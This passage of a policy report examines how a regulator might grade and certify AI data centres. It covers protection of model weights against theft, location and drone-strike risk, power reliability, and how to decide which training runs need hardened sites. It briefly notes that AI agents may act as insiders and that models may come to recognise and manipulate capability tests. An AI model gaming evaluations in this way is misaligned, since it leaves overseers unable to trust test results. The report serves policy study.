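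Smaller questions would affect an inspector's work more directly. The SL5 Task Force's June edition leaves open whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building, how strong the rack shielding should be, and whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time. The March text also lists the figure for the data cap as unresolved, along with doubts about monitoring staff in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. Another open question there is whether certification by a company's own security chief gives any real assurance. Two inspectors could therefore both follow the Standard and reach opposite conclusions about the same enclave.

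### NIST's draft guidance

The US government has begun writing its own guidance. On 27 July 2026 NIST published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). NIST already had security guidance for supercomputers, so Guo and Tomlinson examined how AI data centres differ from them. They divide a centre into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management.

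Several of Guo and Tomlinson's findings make certification harder. Firmware is one of the most serious weak points, because an intruder there can evade the operating system's security and survive a complete reinstallation. An accelerator that does not clear its memory properly may leave traces of one customer's data that the next customer can read. Frequent equipment failures at the largest sites make signs of an attack harder to find. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as potential insiders, since they act with some independence inside the system.

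At shared sites, they describe a "Trust Dilemma": customers want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator has to defend the building's systems against both. A site with several developers, such as Colossus 2, might therefore need protection between its tenants as well as around its perimeter. Training across sites adds exposure. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre to train models across them, an arrangement that the SL5 Standard may rule out.

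Guo and Tomlinson recommend that operators log requests to models and the responses, monitor access to data and weights, and adopt zero trust, under which the system continuously checks every user, device and program, including those already inside. They also recommend confidential computing, hardware that verifies software before it runs, and final approval by a person for critical actions, such as putting a model into service. They want security and verification built into a centre from the start, and they note that audits based on occasional snapshots suit AI systems poorly because these systems change so often.

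The draft defines no security levels and has hardly any measurable requirements, so it could not yet support a certificate. It also covers only the computing environment. A separate effort covers the building, perimeter, power and cooling controls, staff and supply chain, although the draft does describe some threats from insiders and suppliers. It deals mainly with what the SL5 Standard calls the network and machine streams.

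The guidance is voluntary for private companies. NIST writes such publications under a law on the security of federal information systems, and they do not apply to national security systems without special approval. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 25 September 2026 and does not appear to have issued a later version by early December. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, presents the draft as carrying out the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Guo and Tomlinson say only that their analysis should lay the groundwork for later guidelines.

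### Where existing standards fall short

A regulator might try to avoid the wait by using standards that companies already follow. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, examines whether those standards would be adequate. Its survey includes four NIST publications (the Cybersecurity Framework, the AI Risk Management Framework, SP 800-53 and SP 800-171), the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, the SOC 2 audit scheme and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

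The analysis covers sites that a single company owns entirely and uses only to train frontier models. This is a relatively simple case, with no other tenants and no public users. Even so, the think tank concludes that none of the most common standards was designed for it. Many of the standards' controls remain essential, but some of the assumptions behind them do not hold.

One such assumption is that dangerous traffic crosses a boundary where security equipment can inspect it. Most traffic in a training cluster flows between accelerators inside the building, in enormous volumes and often over links where nothing can inspect or block it. Monitoring tools that work in an office network may be unable to keep up. Responding to an alarm is also more expensive, because isolating part of the cluster can stop a training run, and each idle hour costs a great deal.

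The management network is another weak point. Administrators use it to start, update and repair machines remotely, so an intruder who controlled it could affect the whole cluster. Existing standards also cover checkpoints inadequately, and the think tank recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system.

It also points out that a few companies supply most of the specialised hardware, so buyers have little bargaining power. This is a problem for the SL5 Standard because several of its controls depend on developers persuading chipmakers to change their designs. Finally, standards for unclassified data centres seldom require enough protection against radio emissions, which a capable state might exploit.

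The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) partly fills the gap on model files. In version 1.1 of its AI controls matrix, announced in July, 13 of the 247 control objectives concern the security of models, including their weights. For the remaining gaps, the Foundation for American Innovation advises starting with the high-impact controls in NIST's catalogue and adding an overlay for AI training. Thiergart and colleagues used the same catalogue and method for the SL5 Standard, so a regulator could combine the two with little adaptation.

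### Which levels have a usable standard

The table compares the documents level by level. "Usable" means an operator could follow the text and an inspector could check the result. RAND's column includes only some of the outside standards RAND lists. Guo and Tomlinson do not grade their advice, so its position is inferred from the controls RAND assigns to each level. The table places each gap according to the attackers it concerns.

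| Level | RAND: outside standards in its lists | Thiergart and colleagues | Guo and Tomlinson | Foundation for American Innovation | Usable standard for a training site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | First stage of the US government's zero trust model | Not covered | Access control and logging | Existing standards mostly apply | Yes, general IT standards |
| SL2 | NIST's framework for secure software development | Not covered | Zero trust | Existing standards mostly apply | Mostly, general IT standards |
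| SL3 | NIST SP 800-171, for sensitive unclassified data | Not covered | Monitoring of access to data and models | Gaps for checkpoints and management networks | Partly |
| SL4 | FedRAMP High, for sensitive government cloud services | Not covered | Confidential computing and limits on data flow | Further gaps for firmware and radio emissions | No |
| SL5 | Protection equal to that of Top Secret compartmented information | 43 controls with long lead times | Nothing specific to this level | Same gaps as SL4 | Incomplete draft |

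RAND lists controls for SL4, but nobody appears to have turned them into a standard. This gap may matter most in the near term. SL4 is the lowest level meant to stop ordinary operations by capable states, and a regulator might choose it first because SL5 is so demanding. Regulators could probably adapt parts of the SL5 Standard, including the cap on outgoing data and the tests of accelerators, but they would still have to decide how far to relax its other requirements.

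### What level sites meet today

Leading developers' sites are almost certainly below SL5. In 2024, RAND considered that level impossible to reach, partly because some of the necessary products did not exist. The SL5 Standard's findings on Nvidia's chips suggest that this was still true in March 2026, at least for the machine stream. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project still developing a technical roadmap with AI developers, data centre operators and chip suppliers. A staff profile from MATS, an AI safety research programme, reports that the team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers.

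The target date for SL5 also shows how much work remains. In the May 2025 conference talk *Security*, Task Force co-lead Thiergart (2025) hoped to make SL5 possible for US developers within three years, and ideally sooner. Ten months later, the Standard gave a target of 2028 or 2029.

It is less clear how far below SL5 the sites are. RAND's experts generally understood that many organisations already had many of the listed protections, especially those for the lower levels, but RAND did not grade any company, and neither Guo and Tomlinson nor the SL5 Standard grades named sites. A developer may meet SL3 in its data centre but not in its offices, or have strong controls on its network and weak ones on its suppliers. By RAND's reasoning, the weaker part would set the level. If a regulator required SL5 for training today, it probably could not approve any site.

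## Location, reliability and scale, and how to combine them into one tier

RAND's levels grade how well a site resists thieves. A regulator would also want to know which country the site is in, how easily someone could disable it and how large a model it could train. Salvador's scheme grades none of these.

### Law and ownership

A Brookings paper from August 2026 examines the risks of building frontier AI data centres outside the United States. The question became pressing in May 2025, when President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build such centres there. The paper is the first in a series supported by Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

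Security controls protect least against the host government's legal powers. It may be able to make a company disclose data or change how it runs a site, and guards have to admit an official with a valid order. Brookings warns that even close allies' laws do not always suit US interests. Encryption could still protect the weights if the developer kept the keys in its home country and the chips never exposed decrypted data, but Thiergart and colleagues found that current accelerators cannot do all of this. Until they can, a regulator should probably assume that a determined host government could obtain any weights at the site.

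Ownership is separate from location, since a foreign company can own a site in the US and a US company can run one abroad. Gulf states have already used their sovereign wealth to buy into AI infrastructure. An investor who only supplies money has little access to the weights, but one who hires the staff and chooses the suppliers has a great deal. So the regulator would need to check who controls daily operations as well as who holds the shares.

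Brookings also worries about dependency. If a large part of US computing capacity were in one foreign country, its government could use that as leverage in a dispute, and moving the capacity elsewhere would be slow and expensive. Brookings draws an imperfect comparison with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips. An inspector grading one building cannot detect this risk, because it depends on how many other sites are in the same country. A regulator would have to limit total capacity abroad, separately from any site's grade.

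The main argument for building abroad is electricity. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) estimates that 60 per cent of the data centre capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, and names limited power as the biggest constraint on construction. Some other countries offer plentiful energy and fast permits. Training can take place far from a model's users, whereas sites that answer their queries work better nearby. This makes training easier to move abroad, but it also makes a rule against moving it less burdensome for developers. A developer could train at home and serve foreign customers from foreign sites without slowing the service, although those sites would then hold copies of the finished weights.

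### Physical attacks in 2026

On 1 March, Iranian drones struck Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, in what the American Security Project describes as the first publicly confirmed military attack on AI-capable data centres. According to Brookings, Iranian state media said Iran targeted the Bahrain site because it supported US military and intelligence operations. A commercial training run could therefore be in danger because of another customer in the same building.

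More than six months after the strikes, one site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, and Amazon had given no date for completing repairs, according to the news story *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, reported that some of the data losses were irreversible. A developer who kept every checkpoint at such a site could lose a whole training run.

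Investors may already be reacting to the strikes. Officials had announced OpenAI as the first tenant of a planned five-gigawatt complex in the Emirates, but the company had still not signed a lease in September. The deal appears to have stalled, according to the news story, which does not establish that the strikes were the reason.

In October, data centres became the latest targets of Russia's and Ukraine's air campaigns against each other, according to Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026). KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report, describes three attacks within a week on sites owned by the technology group Yandex. Those sites housed all three of the company's working supercomputers. On 14 October drones hit Russia's biggest data centre, at Balakovo, which belongs to the bank Sberbank. Neither company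 has said whether the attacks damaged any supercomputers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* presents the Yandex strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. On 19 October a Russian ballistic missile hit a site owned by the telecommunications company Datagroup, which said it could not restore operations there, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

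Balakovo is several hundred kilometres from Ukraine, so it might well have passed a rule based on distance from the border. The range of a likely enemy's drones and missiles is a better measure, and it changes as weapons improve. The harm from an attack also depends on how easily the owner can replace the equipment. Mikhail Klimarev, an IT expert, told Reuters that sanctions could make replacing Russian chips a long process.

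Some Russian commentators argued, on weak evidence, that Sberbank protects its sites better than Yandex. They noted that Sberbank reported no disruption, while Yandex's taxi and food delivery services did. But an outage in a taxi service is obvious to the public, and the large supercomputer planned for Balakovo is not due to start work until 2027.

Operators can reinforce buildings, put them underground, jam drones or install air defences. Brookings considers these measures costly and says they may not reliably protect against sustained swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply. Private operators cannot provide most air defence themselves, so a site's safety depends partly on what the host state will defend. The American Security Project points out that no legal framework defines what the US government owes privately owned American sites abroad.

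A location grade can also become wrong overnight. The Gulf sites had the same buildings and guards the day after the strikes as the day before. A regulator would need the power to review a certificate when the danger around a site changes, even if the operator has changed nothing.

### Power and water from outside the site

A saboteur may be able to disable a data centre without approaching it, by attacking its water supply. Large sites can use up to five million gallons of water a day, and a cooling failure can shut down or destroy the hardware. The American Security Project found that most water systems serving the big clusters of data centres are municipal utilities or rural cooperatives with few IT staff and outdated control software.

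Hackers have already broken into the kinds of utility that data centres depend on. Volt Typhoon, a group linked to the Chinese government, spent ten months inside the systems of a small Massachusetts utility that distributes electricity and treats drinking water. In November 2023 Iranian hackers forced a Pennsylvania water authority to run its equipment by hand. Neither case involved an attack on a data centre.

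Damage can also spread from a data centre to the power grid. Intruders could change when a large site runs its computing jobs, raising or cutting its demand by more than 100 megawatts at once, which might cause failures across the local grid.

An on-site power plant makes a data centre less dependent on the grid, but the plant needs fuel and is itself a target. In the US, protesters and anti-AI groups have thrown homemade explosives at generators and other equipment outside data centres. The American Security Project notes that existing inspections concentrate on the site, while other regulators oversee the power and water systems that supply it. An AI regulator would probably have no right to inspect the local waterworks, but it could require the operator to show how long the site can run, or how safely it can stop, when each outside supply fails.

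### What the Uptime Institute's tiers measure

In the mid-1990s, the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres but does not build or run them, created a widely used scheme for grading their power and cooling. The scheme does not cover theft. Each tier includes everything in the tiers below it. Uptime Institute (2021) and Uptime Institute's *Data Center Site Infrastructure Tier Standard* (2010) describe the tiers as follows.

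| Tier | What the site has | What can still interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| I, Basic Capacity | Dedicated cooling, a backup generator and equipment that covers brief power cuts | Maintenance, and most failures |
| II, Redundant Capacity | Spare power and cooling equipment | Maintenance, a break in a supply line and some equipment failures |
| III, Concurrently Maintainable | A second supply path, so staff can switch off any part for planned work | Unplanned equipment failure or operator error |
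| IV, Fault Tolerant | A layout that contains any single failure before it reaches the computers | Several failures at once |

The 2010 standard, which covers how staff run a site, explicitly leaves out security because company management, auditors and outside regulators are responsible for it. A Tier IV data centre could therefore protect model weights very poorly. An AI regulator that called its own grades "tiers" would have to explain to operators and investors how its tiers differ from these.

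The Uptime Institute's tiers specify the results a site must achieve and let the owner choose how to achieve them, much as RAND defines its levels by the attackers a site must resist. In 2009 the institute removed all references to expected downtime per year from the tiers, because how staff run a site can matter as much as its design. It attributes more than 70 per cent of downtime to human error.

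The institute certifies a site in stages. Consultants first review the design documents and issue a certificate that lasts two years. They then visit the finished building and watch tests, including one that cuts the power. The institute says contractors build more than 85 per cent of designs incorrectly. It sells these inspections, so it benefits from a high figure, but even a much lower one would justify inspecting the finished building as well as the plans.

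A regulator could not easily make these certificates compulsory. Only the Uptime Institute may issue them, so it would control access to the AI market. AWS's *Uptime Institute Tiers* says the company generally designs its data centres to the central requirement of Tier III but has chosen not to hold a certified tier. A rule requiring certification would exclude those sites until AWS changed its policy, even if their power and cooling were already good enough.

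### Whether a training run needs high uptime

A training run can stop and resume from its latest checkpoint, whereas a bank's payment system has to work continuously. If a 90-day run has four site-wide power failures, and each causes 12 hours of downtime and erases the hour of work since the last save, the developer loses 52 hours, or about 2.4 per cent of the run. Hardware failures interrupt large runs far more often than that, so developers already need good methods for restarting.

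Avoiding such a small loss may not be worth the cost. The American Security Project describes a fully fault-tolerant data centre as one whose operator duplicates the entire system, including the AI hardware. A developer with twice as many chips would usually gain more by training on all of them than by keeping half in reserve. The Uptime Institute advises owners that Tier IV is not always better than Tier II, because the right choice depends on what the site is for. For training, the choice is mostly commercial, and a regulator has little reason to insist on Tier IV.

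Some parts of reliability matter for security. Locks, cameras, alarms and network monitoring must keep working when the main power supply fails, or an attacker could cut the power to get in. Emergency repairs also bring hurried outside contractors into restricted areas. A regulator could require backup power for all the protective systems and let the developer decide how much of the computing hardware to cover.

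Resistance to sabotage is harder to judge from an uptime grade. Engineers who add spare equipment assume that most failures are independent. If each of two power supplies has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given week, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail in the same week is 0.01 per cent. That calculation no longer holds for sabotage, because someone who can cut one power cable can probably cut the other, particularly if both run through the same trench. Inspectors would have to check that the two supplies are far apart and that no single control system can switch off both.

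Backing up checkpoints in another region protects a training run against a missile strike, as the permanent losses at the Amazon sites suggest, but it also gives thieves a second site to target. The backup site would need the same protection against theft as the training site, though it would need very few accelerators.

### How a site's size limits what it can train

Four quantities determine how much training a site can do:

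training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves. It is below 100 per cent because chips wait for data, for one another and for repairs. Take a site with 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is roughly the speed of an H100 on 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the result is:

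100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is three times Salvador's threshold for a Training Authorization. The site performs 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second, so it reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Its theoretical peak, 10²⁰ operations per second, is the level at which the revoked 2023 US executive order required owners to report a computing cluster, according to *Certified Safe*.

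A facility at ControlAI's compute licence threshold of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would take just over three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at full utilisation and almost eight years at 40 per cent.

A regulator can also use the formula in reverse to estimate how many chips a training run needs. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, a developer needs about 32,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. Over nine months, roughly the longest run that Epoch AI considers worthwhile, it needs about 10,700. A site with far fewer chips is unlikely to complete such a run alone, though a developer might split the work among several sites.

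Chip count and peak speed are easier for an inspector to check than utilisation and running time, which depend on what the developer does. Inspectors can count the chips and look up their peak speed, provided the certificate specifies the number format, because many chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A cautious regulator could assume 100 per cent utilisation, which no real run achieves, to find the shortest possible time. For the site with 100,000 chips, that is less than 12 days.

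The answer also goes out of date. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given performance every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that continued, a developer in two years' time would need an eighth as much computing for the same performance, so about 4,000 chips could do in 90 days what takes 32,000 today.

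### Whether size should count in a site's favour

There is a good argument that a larger site should need more protection to earn a security certificate, and that its size should not raise its grade, even though it can host more ambitious work. A larger site can train more dangerous models, and one attack on it can destroy more. It can also finish a training run sooner. A run that used all of Colossus 2 could pass 10²⁶ FLOP within days, so an inspector who came once a month could easily miss it.

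Many large operators can probably afford better guards, engineers and equipment, but the security grade would already reflect what they had bought, so a bonus for size would count it twice. A stronger argument for the bonus is that a large site can hold an entire training run and so avoid long-distance links, which Thiergart and colleagues doubt anyone can secure against a state. The regulator could recognise that advantage when it assesses the run's network, without rewarding a large site whose runs still span several locations.

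It is harder to say how much extra protection size alone should require. A site with 100,000 chips might only serve a public model to customers, while a small site might store the weights of a very dangerous one. A regulator that relied only on size would demand too much of the first and too little of the second. A reasonable compromise would be to set a minimum requirement for any site large enough to complete a covered run within, say, 90 days. The regulator could then raise that requirement, but never lower it, based on the most sensitive model the site trains or stores. Operators just above the cut-off would have a reason to split their sites, so the regulator would have to count linked buildings as one site.

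### Averages, lowest scores and separate grades

No known published proposal combines these criteria for AI data centres, so a comparison of possible rules has to rely on analysis and invented scores. The table shows scores for three imaginary sites, from 1 to 5, where 5 is best.

| Site | Security | Location | Reliability | Capacity | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: large, reliable, poorly guarded | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.25 | 2 |
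| B: small, well guarded, basic power | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3.25 | 1 |
| C: large, well guarded, bad location | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.25 | 2 |

The average gives a dangerous answer for site A. Site A scores 4.25, well above the 3.25 of the much safer site B, even though thieves could easily copy its weights and neither spare generators nor extra chips would stop them. Giving security more weight helps only slowly, because it would have to count for more than two thirds of the total before site A's average fell below 3. Averaging also treats each step on a scale as the same size, but RAND's levels are unevenly spaced, and the move from SL3 to SL4 is especially large.

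The lowest-score rule rightly gives site A a 2, following RAND's reasoning that extra protection in one place does not make up for weakness in another. But RAND applies that reasoning to different ways of stealing the same weights, and it does not apply to every criterion here. Site B scores 1 only because it is small, though it might be an excellent place to store or fine-tune a sensitive model. Its owner could raise the score by buying more chips, which would make the site more attractive to thieves. Even without the capacity score, site B would get a 2 because of its power supply, although an outage does not give anyone the weights.

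A better rule would grade the risk of theft separately from the risk of disruption. A site's tier, which determines the models it may train, could be the lower of two scores, one for security controls and one for legal and ownership risks that might give an outsider access to the weights. A separate resilience grade could cover physical danger, outside supplies and backup power. Capacity would not be scored and would only affect how much protection the site needs.

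Under this rule, site A would be in tier 2, and site B would be in tier 5 with a low resilience grade. Site C's tier depends on why its location score is poor. If the host government can demand the weights, it belongs in tier 2. If the problem is drones, it could stay in tier 5 for protection against theft, with a low resilience grade. A single location score would hide this difference, so the regulator would need to split that score before combining it with the others.

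The Uptime Institute already uses a two-part grade of this kind. Its 2010 standard adds Gold, Silver or Bronze to a site's tier (for example, "Tier III–Gold") to show how well the staff run the site and how far they have dealt with the risks of the building and its location. Low location risk is a minimum requirement for Gold and Silver, however good the staff are. Gold sites need a new certificate after five years, Silver sites after three and Bronze sites after one. An AI regulator would probably want shorter periods, but it could also recertify weaker sites sooner.

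Two grades would also let the regulator be stricter about theft than about disruption. A developer whose training run is destroyed bears most of the loss, so it has a strong reason to choose a resilient site even without a rule. But much of the harm from stolen weights falls on other people. The regulator might still set a minimum for resilience where the government depends on the model or where losing one site would remove a large share of the country's computing capacity.

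## Deciding which training runs need a hardened site

A developer must choose where to train a model before training starts, but it finds out what the model can do only during training or later. Sending every large run to a hardened site means paying for protection that many runs do not need. But if the developer waits for evidence that a model is dangerous, the model may already be stored at a site not designed to protect it.

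OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026 while developing its Astra model. Within a few days, internal tests showed large advances in coding and hacking. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety policy. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI gave the weights stronger protection and encryption, and paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

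Eleven days later, many of these jobs were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure environments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports great cost and delays to the company's research. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.

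The episode is an imperfect test of a rule about hardened sites. OpenAI was also responding to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the new controls are also meant to contain a model, while a hardened site is mainly meant to prevent theft. Still, a leading developer discovered halfway through a project that its research environment was not secure enough, and work stopped while engineers fixed it.

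A regulator that wanted to decide earlier could base its decision on the amount of computing a developer plans to use, the capabilities the developer forecasts, or the results of capability tests on checkpoints.

### Training compute

The planned number of operations is available first and is the easiest of the three measures to check, which is partly why Salvador uses it as his filter. But it can't be used to tell what the model is for. A very large model that generates video might need as much computing as one that writes software, but be of little use to a hacker.

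A fixed threshold also becomes less selective as sites grow. If every frontier run exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold cannot help a regulator choose which runs belong in the few hardened sites. *Certified Safe* lists five major challenges for the scheme, one of which is that a compute threshold may fail to filter out safe models.

The threshold can also be too high, because developers need less computing each year to reach a given ability. Salvador proposed 10²⁶ FLOP in August 2024. If the computing needed for a given performance has kept halving every eight months, as it did from 2012 to 2023, it halved three and a half times in the 28 months to December 2026. A model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP when he wrote would now need about 9 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth of his threshold. This estimate is rough because the historical rate is for predicting text, and the computing needed for hacking or biology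 skills may have fallen at a different rate.

The regulator could lower the threshold at the same pace, but the case for doing so depends on the type of danger. Help with building a biological weapon is about as harmful from an old model as from a new one. A hacking model may lose much of its value once defenders have better models and have repaired the flaws it can find. A falling threshold therefore makes more sense for biology than for hacking, though it would cover many more developers each year.

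Some gains in capability don't require a large training run. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation, and the computing used for the small run then greatly understates what the model can do. Better ways of using a finished model also help. Salvador's example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and which immediately improved every model capable enough to benefit. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* likewise notes that models sometimes improve without major new training runs.

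Salvador's threshold includes fine-tuning, but small changes to existing models would probably escape review by his certification board. One such change could make a model dangerous while its weights remain at a site that the regulator approved for a weaker model.

Periodic retesting would partly fix this. In October 2024, Anthropic committed to fully reassessing a model after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more operations, or after six months of accumulated improvements made since its main training. The interval had been three months, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says led teams to prioritise frequent testing over thorough testing. A regulator could require new tests every six months for any stored model above a certain size, and move the weights if the results warranted it.

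### Forecast capability

Salvador would base the choice of site on a capability forecast, which is closer to what the regulator wants to know. This approach works only if developers can predict dangerous abilities reasonably well, and the evidence on that is mixed.

AI developers are good at predicting a model's loss, which measures its average error on text. According to its 2023 technical report, OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth. It acknowledged that other abilities were hard to predict. On one reasoning test, scores had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

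Loss is also only an indirect guide to how much security a model needs. It measures how well the model predicts the next word, but a thief would want the model for what it can do. *Certified Safe* cites a method for turning a predicted loss into predicted abilities, but concedes that it may not detect abilities that appear suddenly. Salvador gives the example of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. No model trained before 2020 did much better than guessing, but by 2024 the best models matched human experts.

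Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many such jumps come from the way tests are scored rather than from sudden gains in skill. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model passes only if it gets all of them right. If its success rate on each step rises steadily from 80 to 90 to 95 per cent, its pass rate jumps from 11 to 35 to 60 per cent.

This is only partly reassuring, because a cyberattack may also need every step to work, so the sudden rise could still have real effects. But developers could forecast the rise better by tracking success on the separate steps, such as finding a flaw or escaping detection, where an improvement would show up earlier than in the overall pass rate.

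Choosing a safety margin is also difficult. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, once kept a sixfold buffer between its models and the next danger threshold. It dropped the figure in 2024, saying that the science of evaluation was too immature for it to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. In July 2026 it still could not specify in great detail, ahead of time, which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. A regulator should therefore expect wide margins of error in any forecast based on such tests.

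Some thresholds are a poor basis for choosing a site, even if test scores could be forecast perfectly. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and seems likely to cause further acceleration. No test of a single checkpoint could establish this second condition. Anthropic changed the threshold in April and July 2026 and admits that it has been hard to define in practice.

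A probability would be more useful than a predicted score for choosing a site. A developer could estimate a 15 per cent chance that its model will cross a particular threshold, and over several runs the regulator could check whether such estimates were about right. Salvador recommends checkpoint forecasts under any form of regulation, to learn how predictable training is. Developers could start recording such forecasts now, without a law or a hardened site.

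### Capability measured at checkpoints

Testing a checkpoint provides evidence about an existing model instead of a prediction. Salvador suggests running small tests very often, medium-sized ones often and the full set at regular intervals. Before testing, the developer should fine-tune the checkpoint briefly, because a model fresh from pretraining may have abilities that prompting alone does not reveal.

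Even good tests tend to underestimate a model. Testers have limited time, and outsiders may later find better tools or prompts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, therefore treats a one-off test result as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. Models may also come to recognise and manipulate tests, a possibility Anthropic raises in its policy.

Developers can also overestimate a model's capabilities, because they rarely test the dangerous act itself and instead use proxies such as hacking exercises or biology questions. According to OpenAI, a low score on some of these can rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. The company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that possibility, even though it had no direct evidence of the capability.

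A regulator should probably follow the same rule, because proof takes time. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concludes that the model does meet the threshold. Astra is the first model the company has placed at that level. If the duty to protect the weights had begun only with the second announcement, a model at an inadequately protected site could have stayed there for 25 days.

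The more basic problem with testing at checkpoints is that the results arrive after the developer has chosen the site. A planned move would be cheaper than an emergency one, so the developer could pretrain the model at an ordinary site and move it to a hardened one for reinforcement learning, when skills such as hacking may improve quickly. However, anyone who stole the pretrained model could do the reinforcement learning themselves, so this works only if that stage is expensive or hard to copy.

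Reinforcement learning is also awkward to isolate, because the model may need to run programs, browse websites or use other software to practise. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the other jobs one at a time. A site with no outside connections would need its own copies of the software and websites, and some tasks might not be possible there.

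The FRONTIER Act, a US bill introduced in July, would allow a late intervention of this sort. Sexton (2026) describes the bill in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. Government-licensed private auditors would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton is mainly concerned with releases, and would use both training volume and capability to define which models need vetting.

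The three measures work best in sequence. The regulator can use a low compute threshold to identify the developers that must submit a forecast, use the forecast to decide which site a run needs, and use checkpoint tests to correct that decision. Any result that does not rule out a dangerous capability should count in favour of more protection, because the later the regulator acts, the more copies of the model there are to move.

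### What developers' own policies require

The leading developers already link dangerous capabilities to security in their own policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both changed theirs substantially in 2025 and 2026.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set AI Safety Levels (ASLs), packages of safeguards for increasingly capable models. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, the company committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, which was close to a company issuing itself a Training Authorization.

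In May 2025 Anthropic applied such a rule based on a forecast. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Sonnet 3.7, then the company's newest model, did not need ASL-3 safeguards, but Anthropic prepared them because it expected that upcoming models might. Claude Opus 4 was the first model it released under them.

That month Anthropic also narrowed what ASL-3 security had to withstand. Previously it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as insiders working for a state. It reasoned that the weapons risk at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that tricks to defeat the safeguards were more likely to cause this than theft. ASL-3 is different from RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop disgruntled employees.

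The biggest loosening came in February 2026, when Anthropic stopped promising to meet its safety standards regardless of what competitors did. It argued that if only the careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It includes RAND's SL4 only in the recommendations, as roughly the security needed for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that automate AI research.

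For the new weapons, the company plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses. For models that can automate research, it promises ambitious projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, but does not commit to reaching a particular security level by the time such models arrive. It would delay developing such a model if it were clearly in the lead, or if all its relevant competitors had strong safeguards and its own were weaker. It would also strongly consider a pause in other cases.

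Anthropic says SL4 security should be strong enough to protect against the most capable attackers who are not bound by a credible set of common rules. Developers under those rules would not need to treat one another as threats. The site a model needs could therefore depend on whether an international agreement exists and who has joined it. A regulator could use this idea, but it would have to decide how far to trust the other parties.

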